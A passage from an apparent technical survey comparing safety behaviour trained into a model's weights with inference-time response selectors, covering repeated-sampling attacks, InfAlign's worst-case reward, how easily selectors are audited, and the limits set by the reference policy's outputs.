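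Behaviour trained into the weights stays with every copy of the model. Someone with the weights can fine-tune it away, but that takes data and computation, while leaving out an inference-time selector takes neither. Training can also prepare a model for attackers who ask repeatedly until they get a harmful response. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. InfAlign has a version for this case, which uses the reward −exp(−10u) to penalise the worst responses most heavily. It raised the win rate on harmlessness, judged by the worst of several responses, by up to 5%.

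A separate selector is easier to check and repair than a reward trained into the model. A developer can run the selector on a fixed set of responses, record which candidates it rejects, and replace it the same day if it has a blind spot. If the developer has trained the same flawed reward into the model, they have to retrain or go back to an earlier version.

A selector also can't return anything that the reference policy never generates. *Generative Value Classifier* counts this as protection, because selection never picks actions without supporting data, but *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* treats it as a fundamental limitation. For safety, the limit matters most on prompts designed to cause harm. If 90% of the responses to such a prompt are harmful, even a perfect scorer with four candidates returns a harmful one 66% of the time. Unless the system can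 refuse outright, the remedy is more samples or a better reference policy.

A hosted service can train the model and keep the selector. To keep targeting the original tilted distribution, it can correct the candidates' scores as Geuter and colleagues correct those of a small model's drafts. This works only if the trained model can still produce every output in that distribution. Training that narrows the model's output too far leaves the selector with less varied candidates.
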